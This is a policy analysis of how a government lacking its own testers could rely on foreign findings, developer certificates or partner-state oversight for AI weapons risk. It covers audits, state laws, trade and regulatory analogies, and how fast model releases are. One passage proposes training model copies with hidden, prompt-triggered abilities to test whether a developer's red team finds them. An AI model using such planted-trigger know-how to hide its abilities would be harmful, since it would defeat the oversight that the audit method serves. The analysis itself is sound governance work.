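The certificate is meant to cover versions that nobody outside the company has tested, so its value depends largely on how it handles changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law can define in advance what counts as a new model. They suggest that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found, and disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whatever the developer calls it. A certificate could adopt the same rule. In the running example, the developer would then have to disclose its decision to add tools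 in April, even though the model itself had not changed. How well this would work with frequent updates depends on more than the wording of the rule.

B would have to negotiate its own terms for incident reporting. It is accepting future releases based on the developer's past conduct, so it needs to know quickly when the process has failed. A developer will naturally report to its own government first, so the certificate would have to require it to notify B as well.

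### Following a procedure and finding a danger

A developer could pass all of these checks with tests too weak to find anything. An auditor can confirm that the testers ran every test on the list, that the right people signed the results, and that nobody released the model before they had signed. This compliance audit shows whether the developer followed its procedure. B also needs a performance audit, which tests whether the procedure finds dangerous capabilities when they are there.

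A developer can follow its testing procedure fully and still miss a dangerous capability. Suppose the procedure requires 40 hours of prompting by trained staff, who complete the 40 hours and find nothing. The developer passes a compliance audit. If an outside team then gets dangerous help from the model in its 60th hour of prompting, the procedure was inadequate, and a developer that keeps following it will make the same mistake with its next model.

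Auditors could test the performance of a developer's team by planting a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability and seeing whether the team finds it. They would train some copies of a model to have an ability, such as knowledge of an invented laboratory method, that appears only under certain kinds of prompting. They would then mix these with ordinary copies and see which ones the team flagged.

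A test would need many copies to be informative. A team that misses one planted ability in ten would still find all of them in a test with ten copies about 35 per cent of the time. With thirty copies, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. A planted ability may also be easier to find than one a model acquired by itself, so even a perfect score would be only moderately reassuring.

Alternatively, the auditors could have outside testers examine some of the models the developer has already passed, and count what its own team missed. This would be better evidence because the models and their abilities would be real. But it takes the same specialists and access as a model finding, so a good performance audit is not much less work than recognizing findings on a sample of the developer's models. The work it saves is on the releases outside the sample.

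### Illinois, California and OpenAI's blueprint

Of existing laws, Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to this option. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third American state with this kind of law for large AI developers, after California and New York. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, presents the audit requirement as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves.

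The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Coverage therefore depends on both the model and the company, a combination that Ball and Ramakrishnan regard as a possible intermediate step. Each covered developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets danger thresholds, assesses its models against them and decides on release.

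From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, the developer must hire a third party every year to carry out "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor's report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

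This is a compliance audit. The auditor has some room to criticize how the company works when assessing its internal controls, but the act doesn't require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the developer's thresholds are sensible. A developer that breaches its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. These are small sums for companies of this size, but they give the developer a reason to write a framework that is easy to comply with.

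The act also covers less than B would need. Its weapons provision applies to a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its separate provision on cyberattacks applies to a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That provision therefore appears to exclude a model that guides a human hacker through an attack step by step, though such help is much of what worries governments now.

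Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions. B is unlikely to see more of the report than the Illinois government does, and the passages on weapons tests are the most likely to be redacted.

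Illinois has its own recognition clause, which requires the agency to designate federal rules that meet certain conditions, including incident reporting and independent audits that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that declares it will follow those rules counts as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets them, and a breach of the federal rules becomes a breach of state law. B could sensibly copy this design, because Illinois can accept another government's rules and still punish a breach. But the clause covers only federal rules, so a developer audited under B's law would still need the Illinois audit.

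California has started by regulating auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed two bills on independent evaluation, CIO Dive reports. As summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first requires a state agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. These organizations will report every year to the agency and the legislature. The second, AB 1405, provides for a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting the audits it covers, according to the summary on CalMatters. The registry would let people report misconduct by an auditor. As summarized, neither law requires a developer to commission an audit.

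The first version of SB 813 was much closer to what B needs. The attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time, based on plans for reducing cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, among others. These bodies would have certified individual AI models and applications and withdrawn the certificate from any that fell short. A developer sued over injury or damage would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its product was certified at the time. Legislators dropped both the certificates and the presumption.

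According to the analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later draft still distinguished between audits of compliance with state law and audits against an "advanced safety standard". Such a standard could have required auditors to measure what the tests find. The enacted law leaves it to working groups to identify standards.

OpenAI wants audits like Illinois's across the United States and beyond. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with safety requirements, including the developer's own framework, internal controls and governance. Common standards would allow "interoperable audits across jurisdictions". OpenAI would benefit, since it could show one audit to several governments. So would B, which could use an audit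 it had not organized or paid for.

But OpenAI's blueprint also proposes that the US government's testing institute evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the institute has the staff and expertise. The institute would examine the models' capabilities, their safeguards and the remaining risk of the product as deployed, and clear thresholds would determine which later versions need another evaluation. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. So even a company with an interest in making audits count for as much as possible accepts that the most capable models need outside testing as well as an audit.

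The audit proposal has drawn criticism that applies equally to Illinois. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) notes that the developer would choose and pay the auditor, who would check compliance with the developer's own framework. She sees no meaningful pool of qualified auditors yet and no common audit standards. She argues that private auditors make sense when there are too many assessments for a government to handle, but that with roughly five leading developers the government could do the work itself, perhaps faster and more independently. She also warns that a single set of standards for every jurisdiction would be easier for the industry to shape.

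That last point should worry B. A lenient audit standard does limited damage when each state writes its own, but if ten states accept certificates under the same lenient standard, none of them has an independent check. But ten separate standards would be hardly better for B, which has no testers and couldn't compare the certificates. Common standards are probably worth the risk if governments write them and auditors publish their methods.

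### One audit of a manufacturer for five regulators

Medical device regulators have solved part of this problem. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began full operation in 2017 after a three-year pilot, the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use the same audit of a manufacturer. They authorize private auditing organizations and monitor their work. These organizations check how the manufacturer designs, makes and tracks its devices against the international quality standard ISO 13485 and the legal requirements of the participating countries where it sells. They do a full audit every three years and a smaller one in each year between. If they find fraud or a threat to public health, they must alert the regulators within five working days.

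Countries use the audits differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the audit reports in place of its own routine inspections. Since 2019, Canada has required manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to hold a certificate under the programme. A manufacturer can therefore host one team of auditors when it might otherwise have hosted several.

The audit doesn't replace the review of the device, so even a company with a perfect audit still needs whatever clearance or licence each country requires for a new heart valve. The FDA also still inspects companies when it suspects a problem, and it keeps the inspections tied to approval of the highest-risk devices. Countries mostly rely on the audit in making their own decisions, rather than recognizing one another's decisions.

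The programme is good evidence that governments with different laws can share an audit of a company's process if they agree on a standard and supervise the auditors together. Governments have done neither for AI. The programme is weaker evidence that a certificate can replace checks on individual releases, since the five regulators kept their product reviews. They could share the factory audit partly because each had staff to review the device itself. B has no such staff, so it would be relying on the certificate in place of its own checks on releases, which none of the five regulators did.

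### The US attempt to precertify software companies

In 2017 the FDA began a pilot to test whether it could rely on an appraisal of the company when overseeing medical software, which companies update far more often than they update a heart valve. It chose nine participants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The idea was similar to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed eight years later.

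Under the design, the FDA would first appraise a company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A company that did well would be precertified and could then release lower-risk software without prior review, and riskier software after a shorter review. In return, it would collect data on how its products performed in use and share the data with the FDA.

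The pilot never fully tested this approach. American law still required the usual review of devices, so the FDA could only test the new method alongside it, on the few products for which participants were seeking the right kind of authorization. In its closing report of September 2022, the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers and that a new system of this kind would need legislation. It also acknowledged that the small number of participants and products had limited what it could learn.

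The pilot couldn't show whether precertification works as a way of finding unsafe software. It does show that when the law requires product review, a regulator can't replace it with company review by administrative decision. B's legislature would probably have to amend its law before a certificate could count as the required weapons-risk assessment.

The plan also depended on small failures that reveal problems early, which AI weapons risk doesn't provide. If a precertified company released a poor heart-rate app, the performance data would show errors, and the company could fix the app before many people came to harm. A developer might release ten models without a biological weapons incident because all ten were safe, or because nobody capable had yet tried to misuse them.

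Companies are also less stable than the argument for regulating them suggests. Within six years of the pilot's start, Google had bought Fitbit, and Pear Therapeutics had filed for bankruptcy. A certificate for an AI developer would need to lapse, or at least lead to a new audit, when the company changes hands or loses most of its testing team.

### When a sound process passes a dangerous model

The main objection to certifying the process is that a developer can do everything well and still release a dangerous model. The methods are immature, as the trial of novices in the laboratory showed, and even a careful team may reach the wrong answer. An error in the certified procedure also recurs with every release. If the procedure never tests the model with database search switched on, the developer will miss the same danger in April, July and October, and B will have accepted all three versions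 in advance. Separate findings by A's institute could repeat the same omission, but B would have a chance to notice it each time.

The developer also has an interest in the result. It still judges its own tests, much as aircraft manufacturers do when a regulator delegates certification work to them, and an auditor who visits once a year can't check every judgment.

Defenders of this option can reply that only certifying the process covers what happens before release and inside the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. The company may never sell that model, so a system built around products on the market might never produce a finding on it. But an attacker could still steal it, and a stolen copy without its safeguards would be more useful for weapons than the public version. Assessing that risk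 requires examining the company itself, including how well it guards the model and whether it screens the staff who can access it.

The reply is right about internal use but slightly overstated about the time before release, because government institutes already test some unreleased models. But the institutes can't learn from testing who inside the company has access to a model, or what the developer did with it before asking them to test it.

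More importantly, the reply shows only that B needs evidence about the company's conduct. It doesn't answer the objection that such evidence can't establish that the October version is safe to sell. B could reasonably accept a certificate for minor changes to a model that someone outside the company has tested, and for the developer's security and internal use. For a release that is significantly more capable than the last, a certificate based on a compliance audit isn't enough. A performance audit with a good record of finding planted and real dangers would be considerably better, but nobody has yet shown that one can be done for biological weapons.

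When a developer uses a model internally, B has no market access to decide on and mainly needs a warning. Illinois requires developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and to send the state agency a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk it poses, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, although most kinds of incident count only once somebody has been hurt. The agency and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The act doesn't mention foreign governments, so B would have to get its warnings from Washington or make direct notice a condition of accepting the certificate.

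## The case for recognizing a partner state's whole oversight system

A finding or a certificate gives B information, but it cannot stop the developer from releasing the October version or make the developer hand over a model used only inside the company. A's government can do both if A's law gives it the power, because the developer's staff and offices are in A. B accepts the work of the government best placed to intervene when it declares system equivalence.

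This power matters more for weapons than for most products, because an attacker abroad can use a model that B has refused. B therefore mostly needs A to stop or repair a dangerous model before it spreads. Between tests, a regulator can also ask about the April tools, follow up an employee's complaint, or deal with a new company whose process nobody has certified. A single judgment about A covers every developer there, so B's few officials could keep one file for each partner state instead of one for each company or model version.

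### A proposal to certify states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than firms or AI projects. It would cover only civilian AI, leaving out systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

The organization would first write minimum standards with national regulators. These could, for example, require each state to license the largest models (say, those trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

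The organization would then check whether each state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues would probably include a test of results, like that of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body against money laundering. Its assessors read a country's rules and also check what the country achieves against 11 "immediate outcomes". National regulators would keep supervising the companies. A state too small to build a regulator could ask the organization to monitor its firms, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

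Certified states would use trade to press others to meet the standard. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialized chips. If state A's parliament took away its regulator's right to inspect models, the certifying organization would withdraw A's certificate. A's developers would then lose their customers in certified states, which would give them a reason to lobby to restore the regulator's powers.

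Trager and colleagues suggest that states could also make these trade bans a condition of certification. Under most agreements, punishing a violator takes political effort that each government would rather leave to another. If every member's law already included the bans, governments would have to make an effort to avoid punishing a violator. However, such an agreement is harder to start and could unravel if one large market left.

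The main reason given for certifying states instead of companies is secrecy. International inspectors working inside the leading developers could learn algorithms and training methods, and some might pass them on. If national regulators do the inspecting, fewer secrets reach other countries, so states with leading developers are more likely to join. National regulators can also respond to a violation faster than the UN Security Council, to which nuclear inspectors refer their most serious cases. And each state can choose how to meet the standards in its own law.

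Their closest model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees aviation and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues note that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Among countries under the FATF, compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. These figures don't show how much the audits contributed. Aircraft also improved greatly, and Trager and colleagues concede that the amount of money laundering is hard to measure.

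The trade pressure is the weakest part of the proposal for AI. An official can see an aircraft land, but can't easily tell whether a company used an uncertified model to design a product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The threat also works only on states that depend more on trade with the certified markets than those markets do on trade with them. If A is the United States, smaller states that withdraw A's certificate cut themselves off from many of the best models.

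Even without the trade bans, B could benefit from the certification, because it would get an outside audit of A's regulator that it couldn't carry out alone. The organization wouldn't need every state to join at the start. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest beginning with a few major players.

### One state judging another

B could also make its own judgment of A under its own law, and that decision would bind nobody else. Under the certification proposal, an international body applies common standards, and every member acts on the same verdict.

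B has more control if it judges A bilaterally. It can set a higher standard than the international minimum, and A may show a close ally material that it would never give to an international organization. But if ten states each assess A, they will repeat much of the same work. A small state will also find it hard to tell a powerful ally that its oversight is no longer good enough. If an international body made that judgment instead, it would take most of the blame.

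Aviation uses both methods. The FAA runs its own assessments alongside ICAO's, and both evaluate a government's ability to supervise its airlines rather than individual airlines. States also make urgent decisions alone. In 2015, the United Kingdom stopped all its flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai.

Trager and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which a club of aligned countries sets standards together. A club would be quicker to form and its members would share more, though outsiders would have less reason to respect its rules. This is probably the most realistic version of B, since the states that would share useful information about weapons tests with each other are mostly allies already.

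### What has to be equivalent

The equivalence test compares outcomes, not rules. B's law might require a licence before release, while A's lets developers release first but allows the regulator to withdraw a model within hours. The two systems are equivalent if they stop roughly the same dangerous models before those models can do comparable harm. It isn't enough that both laws require "rigorous testing".

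B has to compare A's system with the level of protection that B's law is meant to achieve. If B compared it with its own system instead, almost any foreign system would pass, because B has no testers.

Measuring outcomes is also difficult. A food regulator can count outbreaks, but a year without a biological attack says very little about the regulator of AI models. B would have to look at things that come earlier in the chain, much as the FATF does with its immediate outcomes. For AI weapons risk it would need to compare at least these:

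- **Legal duties.** Does A's law oblige developers to assess chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyberattack risks and to act on what they find, or only to publish a policy?
- **Coverage.** Which developers and models fall outside the law? Small companies, models that anyone can download, and models in internal use are the likeliest gaps.
- **Power over models and releases.** Can the regulator demand a model before release with its safeguards off? Can it delay, restrict or withdraw the model if the developer objects?
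- **Technical staff.** Can the regulator run and interpret the tests itself, and do its specialists stay?
- **Enforcement record.** How often has the regulator asked a developer to change something, and what happened when the developer refused?

The enforcement record should count most, because a government can have everything else in place and never use it. But a regulator that has never stopped a release may oversee careful developers, or it may be reluctant to act. B could therefore ask A to go through several past cases in confidence, showing what the regulator knew at each point and what it did. B could also ask whether A's testers find abilities deliberately planted in a model, the same check that auditors might use on a developer's own team.

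### The EU's judgments of American privacy law

The European Union has more experience than anyone in judging whether a foreign legal system is good enough, and its dealings with the United States show how such judgments can fail. Under Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Commission can decide that a foreign country protects personal data adequately. Companies can then send data there without additional safeguards (Satish 2026, *Third Time's the Charm?*). Since 2015, the EU's highest court has asked whether American protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's (Scott 2026, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*).

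The Court of Justice struck down the first two EU-U.S. data-transfer arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. Both times it ruled that American surveillance fell short of EU standards for privacy and for people's means of redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

The Commission approved the third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. The US government had tried to meet the court's objections with an executive order limiting what its intelligence agencies may collect and a new Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. American companies join by certifying themselves (Bloomberg Law, *How EU–US Data Privacy Plan Might Fare in CJEU Appeal*, 2025).

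Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the Commission's decision. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed. *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds. Two concern whether the review court is independent and properly established by law. The third is that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorization, and the fourth is that the president can secretly update the list of purposes for which they may do so. In May 2026, Scott reported that the Court of Justice would hear the case no earlier than the end of the year.

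The American system has changed since the Commission judged it. In January 2025 the US government removed three of the five members of the board that reviews the complaints procedure. According to Satish, that left the board without a quorum and disrupted its annual review. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that checks whether participating companies keep their promises.

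The privacy group noyb then asked the European Commission to withdraw its decision, according to Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas*. Mondaq also notes that the General Court found American protection adequate as of the date of the Commission's decision, so its ruling doesn't settle whether protection is adequate now. In November 2026, officials from both sides said they weren't worried, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

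When a judgment on a whole system fails, everyone who relied on it loses at once. The court objected to what intelligence agencies could do, so even companies that had looked after their data perfectly lost their route. Companies still had other legal tools, such as standard contract clauses, although Satish describes these as more costly and less flexible. B has no such fallback. If it withdrew recognition from A, it would immediately have no valid assessment of any model from A, including those that its hospitals and banks already used.

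Failure on that scale is so disruptive that the accepting government has a strong reason to overlook it. The European Commission can amend or revoke its own decisions, but it was a court that ended both earlier arrangements, after complaints by the activist Max Schrems. B's ministers would be under similar pressure to keep declaring A's oversight equivalent. An agreement could reduce that pressure by setting out in advance what happens if recognition ends. For example, models already in use could remain available for 90 days while B looks for another assessment, and new ones would have to wait.

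The European case also shows how much a judgment on a whole system can take in, since it began with companies' handling of customer data but came to cover the powers of American intelligence agencies. An assessment of AI weapons risk involves security agencies from the start, so B's judgment may depend on parts of A's government that B can't examine. A system that rests on an executive order, as American testing of AI models largely does, can also change faster than B can reassess it.

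### How the United States judges foreign food regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied the same idea more modestly. It signed "systems recognition" arrangements with New Zealand in 2012, Canada in 2016 and Australia in 2017, according to its *Systems Recognition (Food)*. Each side assesses the other and concludes that their food safety programmes are comparable and produce similar results.

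The comparison follows a fixed questionnaire, the International Comparability Assessment Tool, which the FDA modelled on the standards it uses for American states' food programmes. Its ten parts include the legal basis, staff training, inspections, enforcement, outbreaks, resources and laboratories. The foreign regulator fills it in, and FDA specialists review the answers, then visit the country to see whether its practice matches them.

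FDA's *Report of the Systems Recognition Assessment of Canada* describes what this involved for Canada. The FDA asked whether Canada had "a similar, though not necessarily identical, system of protection". Once the documents looked satisfactory, four teams spent one to two weeks in the country in June 2013. One reviewed records of inspections, training and enforcement, and another examined laboratories. The other two watched Canadian inspectors at work in eleven food plants, to check the inspectors more than the food. In an equivalent visit for AI, B's specialists would sit with A's testers while the testers examined a model.

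The FDA gives up less than the European Commission does. Countries can export food to the United States without recognition, and food from the three countries must still meet American rules on matters such as labelling and additives. Recognition lets the FDA cut its routine inspections and sampling of covered foods and spend the time on riskier foods. Importers of certain foods also have less to check, although they must still confirm that the supplier is in good standing with its own regulator. In medicines regulation, this would mostly count as reliance.

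The arrangements also exclude categories where public health or the law calls for a special approach, including infant formula, dietary supplements and the highest grade of dairy products. The two sides meet every year and reassess the arrangement every five years. If one arrangement collapsed, the FDA could go back to more inspections, and food would keep crossing the border in the meantime.

The FDA has a separate procedure, which it calls equivalence, for accepting foreign rules as a basis for entry to the American market. An exporting country requests it, often for a single product. In 2020 the FDA completed an equivalence decision on raw shellfish, initially covering Spain and the Netherlands on one side and the states of Washington and Massachusetts on the other. So even with close trading partners, the FDA grants either broad recognition with weak effects or narrow recognition with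 strong effects. If B accepted every model that A's regulator had allowed, its recognition would be broad and have strong effects.

The FDA began exploring systems recognition in 2010 and has only three partners, all wealthy countries with long-established food regulators. Erik Mettler, then an acting deputy commissioner at the FDA, called recognition "a high bar to reach".

### California's test for federal rules

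SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, already contains a small equivalence test for AI. Its section on incidents, available from Counsel Stack, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

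The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative. The federal text must set standards for incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. As under the Illinois act, a developer can then choose to follow the federal text, and a developer that chooses to do so breaks state law if it doesn't comply with that text. The office must cancel the designation if the federal text stops meeting the conditions.

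Two parts of this design would suit B. Officials can apply the test fairly easily by comparing deadlines and definitions side by side. Cancellation is also compulsory once the conditions lapse, which makes the decision less political, though somebody still has to notice the lapse.

The provision covers only incident reports, so a developer that uses it must still publish its safety framework and meet its other duties under SB 53. Unlike the Illinois agency, California's office may choose not to designate anything, and its clause doesn't cover foreign rules either.

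California also doesn't require copies of the reports filed under the federal rule, so it could accept a federal system as equivalent and stop hearing directly about incidents. This may be tolerable inside one country, but B would need a clause giving it copies, because it would rely on A for warnings as well as assessments.

### The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in late 2026

The entries below apply the five comparisons to the three governments whose systems B would most probably consider. The EU entries follow Articles 2, 51, 55, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act. The US federal government and the United Kingdom have no comparable public statute on AI weapons risk, so their entries mostly describe voluntary practice.

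| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Developers must evaluate models with "systemic risk", reduce the risks and report serious incidents | No federal duty to test; California, New York and Illinois regulate large developers | No dedicated duty to test |
| Coverage | Any developer offering such a model in the EU; the law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers that agree to federal testing; state laws set their own size limits | Developers that cooperate |
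| Power over models and releases | The Commission can demand access, and can restrict or withdraw a model | Federal testers get access by agreement and can't block a release | AISI gets access by agreement and can't block a release |
| Technical staff | The Commission's AI Office, which can appoint outside experts | A testing institute with $10 million a year, and security agencies | AISI, with about eight times the US institute's budget |
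| Enforcement record | Very short: fines for these developers became possible only in August 2026 | None for federal testing, which is voluntary; state laws are new | None, because there is no duty to enforce |

None of the three passes. The EU comes closest on paper, since it alone combines a duty to assess these risks with the power to withdraw a model. But B would have almost no evidence that the Commission uses that power well, or that its staff would find a dangerous capability that a developer had missed. The British government has experienced testers who publish some of what they find, but a developer could ignore them.

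American federal testers have the best access to leading models, but only while developers cooperate, and the state laws don't make up for that dependence. California's SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, but according to an analysis for the state legislature, the bill doesn't prescribe standards for those disclosures.

B could choose a partner other than the developer's home country. The AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, so B could accept European oversight of an American model. B would then be relying on a regulator with legal powers, even while American testing stays voluntary. The arrangement would fail if the developer kept its newest model out of Europe, because the Commission would then have little power over that model.

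A comparison of public laws also misses whatever governments keep secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of public rules on AI, leaves out defence and national security because governments often don't publish their rules there, and an unpublished rule "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". The British or American system may therefore be stronger than the table shows, but B can't credit either government with powers it has never seen.

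### Whether these systems are too new to judge

Most of that table could be out of date within a year. The US institute has changed its name twice since the start of 2025 and has stopped publishing most of its work. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, before all of the original had come into effect. B might not finish its assessment before the systems change again. The US and Canada signed their food safety arrangement in 2016, three years after the FDA's teams visited Canada, and both countries had changed their food safety rules in the meantime. On this view, B should wait until the systems are more stable.

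If B waited, it would have no testers and no partner while developers went on releasing models. B can also judge only part of A's system, and its judgment need not be permanent. The FDA excludes foods it considers unsuitable, and California's clause covers only incident reports. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* notes that EU adequacy decisions can cover a single sector instead of a country.

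B could do the same. It might accept A's handling of incident reports for two years and A's oversight of cyberattack risk for one year, and leave out biological weapons until the tests improve. Each part would lapse on its date unless both governments renewed it. An expiry date also makes the arrangement easier to end, because B can let recognition run out without accusing A of anything. Five years, the FDA's interval, would be far too long for AI. Recognition should end early if, for example, A's regulator loses its power to obtain models, loses a large share of its specialists, or stops sharing reports with B.

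This reply meets most of the objection, but it gives up much of the appeal of system equivalence, which was that one judgment covered everything. With two partial judgments for each partner and a renewal every year or two, B would need permanent staff who understand AI testing and foreign law, and it would still have to find another way to assess the risks it had left out.

Several states in B's position could share that staff. One joint team could visit A's regulator each year, watch its testers at work, and give every participating government the same report. A would then host one team instead of one from each government, and each government would still decide what to recognize. This would be a small version of the certifying body that Trager and colleagues propose, without the trade bans.

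## Which kind of recognition keeps up with model updates

In the running example, the finding on the January version lapses in April, when the developer adds tools. How much the lapse matters to B depends on how often such changes occur and how quickly A and B can deal with each one.

### What can void a finding

Training is the most obvious cause. Training a new model produces new weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), so B can't assume that a finding about the old weights still applies. Further training of an existing model can also add abilities, even if the developer changes only the last digit of the version number.

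A developer can also make a model more capable without further training, by connecting it to tools, giving it a memory of earlier sessions, or letting it spend more computing time on each answer. The EU's voluntary code for developers, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists new tools and more computing time among the changes that can undermine an earlier assessment. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that rules tied to the size of the initial training run miss these gains.

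On 25 August 2026, Anthropic extended its memory feature across its chat and Cowork products and left it on by default for its Free, Pro and Max plans, according to its *Release notes* (2026). For most users this seemingly small change means less retyping, but a weapons assessor would want to check whether memory also lets someone spread a dangerous project over many sessions that each look harmless.

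Weaker safeguards can also void a finding. According to Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, but only Mythos keeps all of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone and limits access to Mythos. TechSpot reports that even on an ordinary coding test, Anthropic scored Fable at 55.8 per cent and Mythos, under its more permissive settings, at 60.9 per cent. B therefore could not rely on a reassuring finding about Fable 5.1 to judge Mythos 5.1.

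Developers also adjust the safeguards of models already on sale. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. A more accurate classifier would have that effect, but so would a more lenient one, so B would need to know which kind of change Anthropic made.

The developer controls all of these changes, so it can test them first and tell governments about them, but it doesn't control when somebody finds a better way to elicit what a model can do. A new prompting method might get help from the January version that A's testers failed to get in six weeks, which would make the finding wrong even though the model hadn't changed.

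A developer also loses control of an open-weight model once it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can train the refusals away, add tools and pass on the altered copy, so a finding that depends on safeguards is worth very little. A's testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves, train the model further on relevant material, and report how much effort they put in. Their finding might stay valid longer than most because it already allows for alterations, but better ways of eliciting the model's capabilities could still overturn it.

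### How often the changes come

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how quickly models can change. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September, according to a later copy of the company's release notes, and Haiku 5.5 came after that. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

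The gaps between the five release dates from June to September were 45, 39, 21 and 6 days. They overstate the pace in one respect, because a new release doesn't always replace the previous one. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5, and its release didn't change Opus. A government that followed only the Fable line would have counted 84 days between the first two versions and 69 between the next two. But the list of releases leaves out changes to tools, memory and safeguards, some of which could be material.

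### How much of the time a finding holds

A simple calculation shows what this pace does to model findings. Suppose that a material change comes every T days and the developer releases it to everyone at once. A's assessment and B's acceptance together take t days. The version in use then has no valid finding for the first t days and has one for the remaining T − t, so the share of time covered is

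1 − t/T

or zero if t is longer than T, because the developer replaces each version before B has accepted a finding on it.

Anthropic's releases from 9 June to 1 September were an average of 42 days apart. If assessing a model and accepting the finding take 30 days, the finding is valid for 12 of every 42 days, or 29 per cent of the time.

Thirty days is optimistic. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days (four weeks) appropriate for most evaluations, which would leave B at most two days to accept the result. The testers in the specimen finding took six weeks, so at this pace their work would give B no coverage. If B took the 90 days that WHO's procedure allows medicines regulators, it would be two versions behind.

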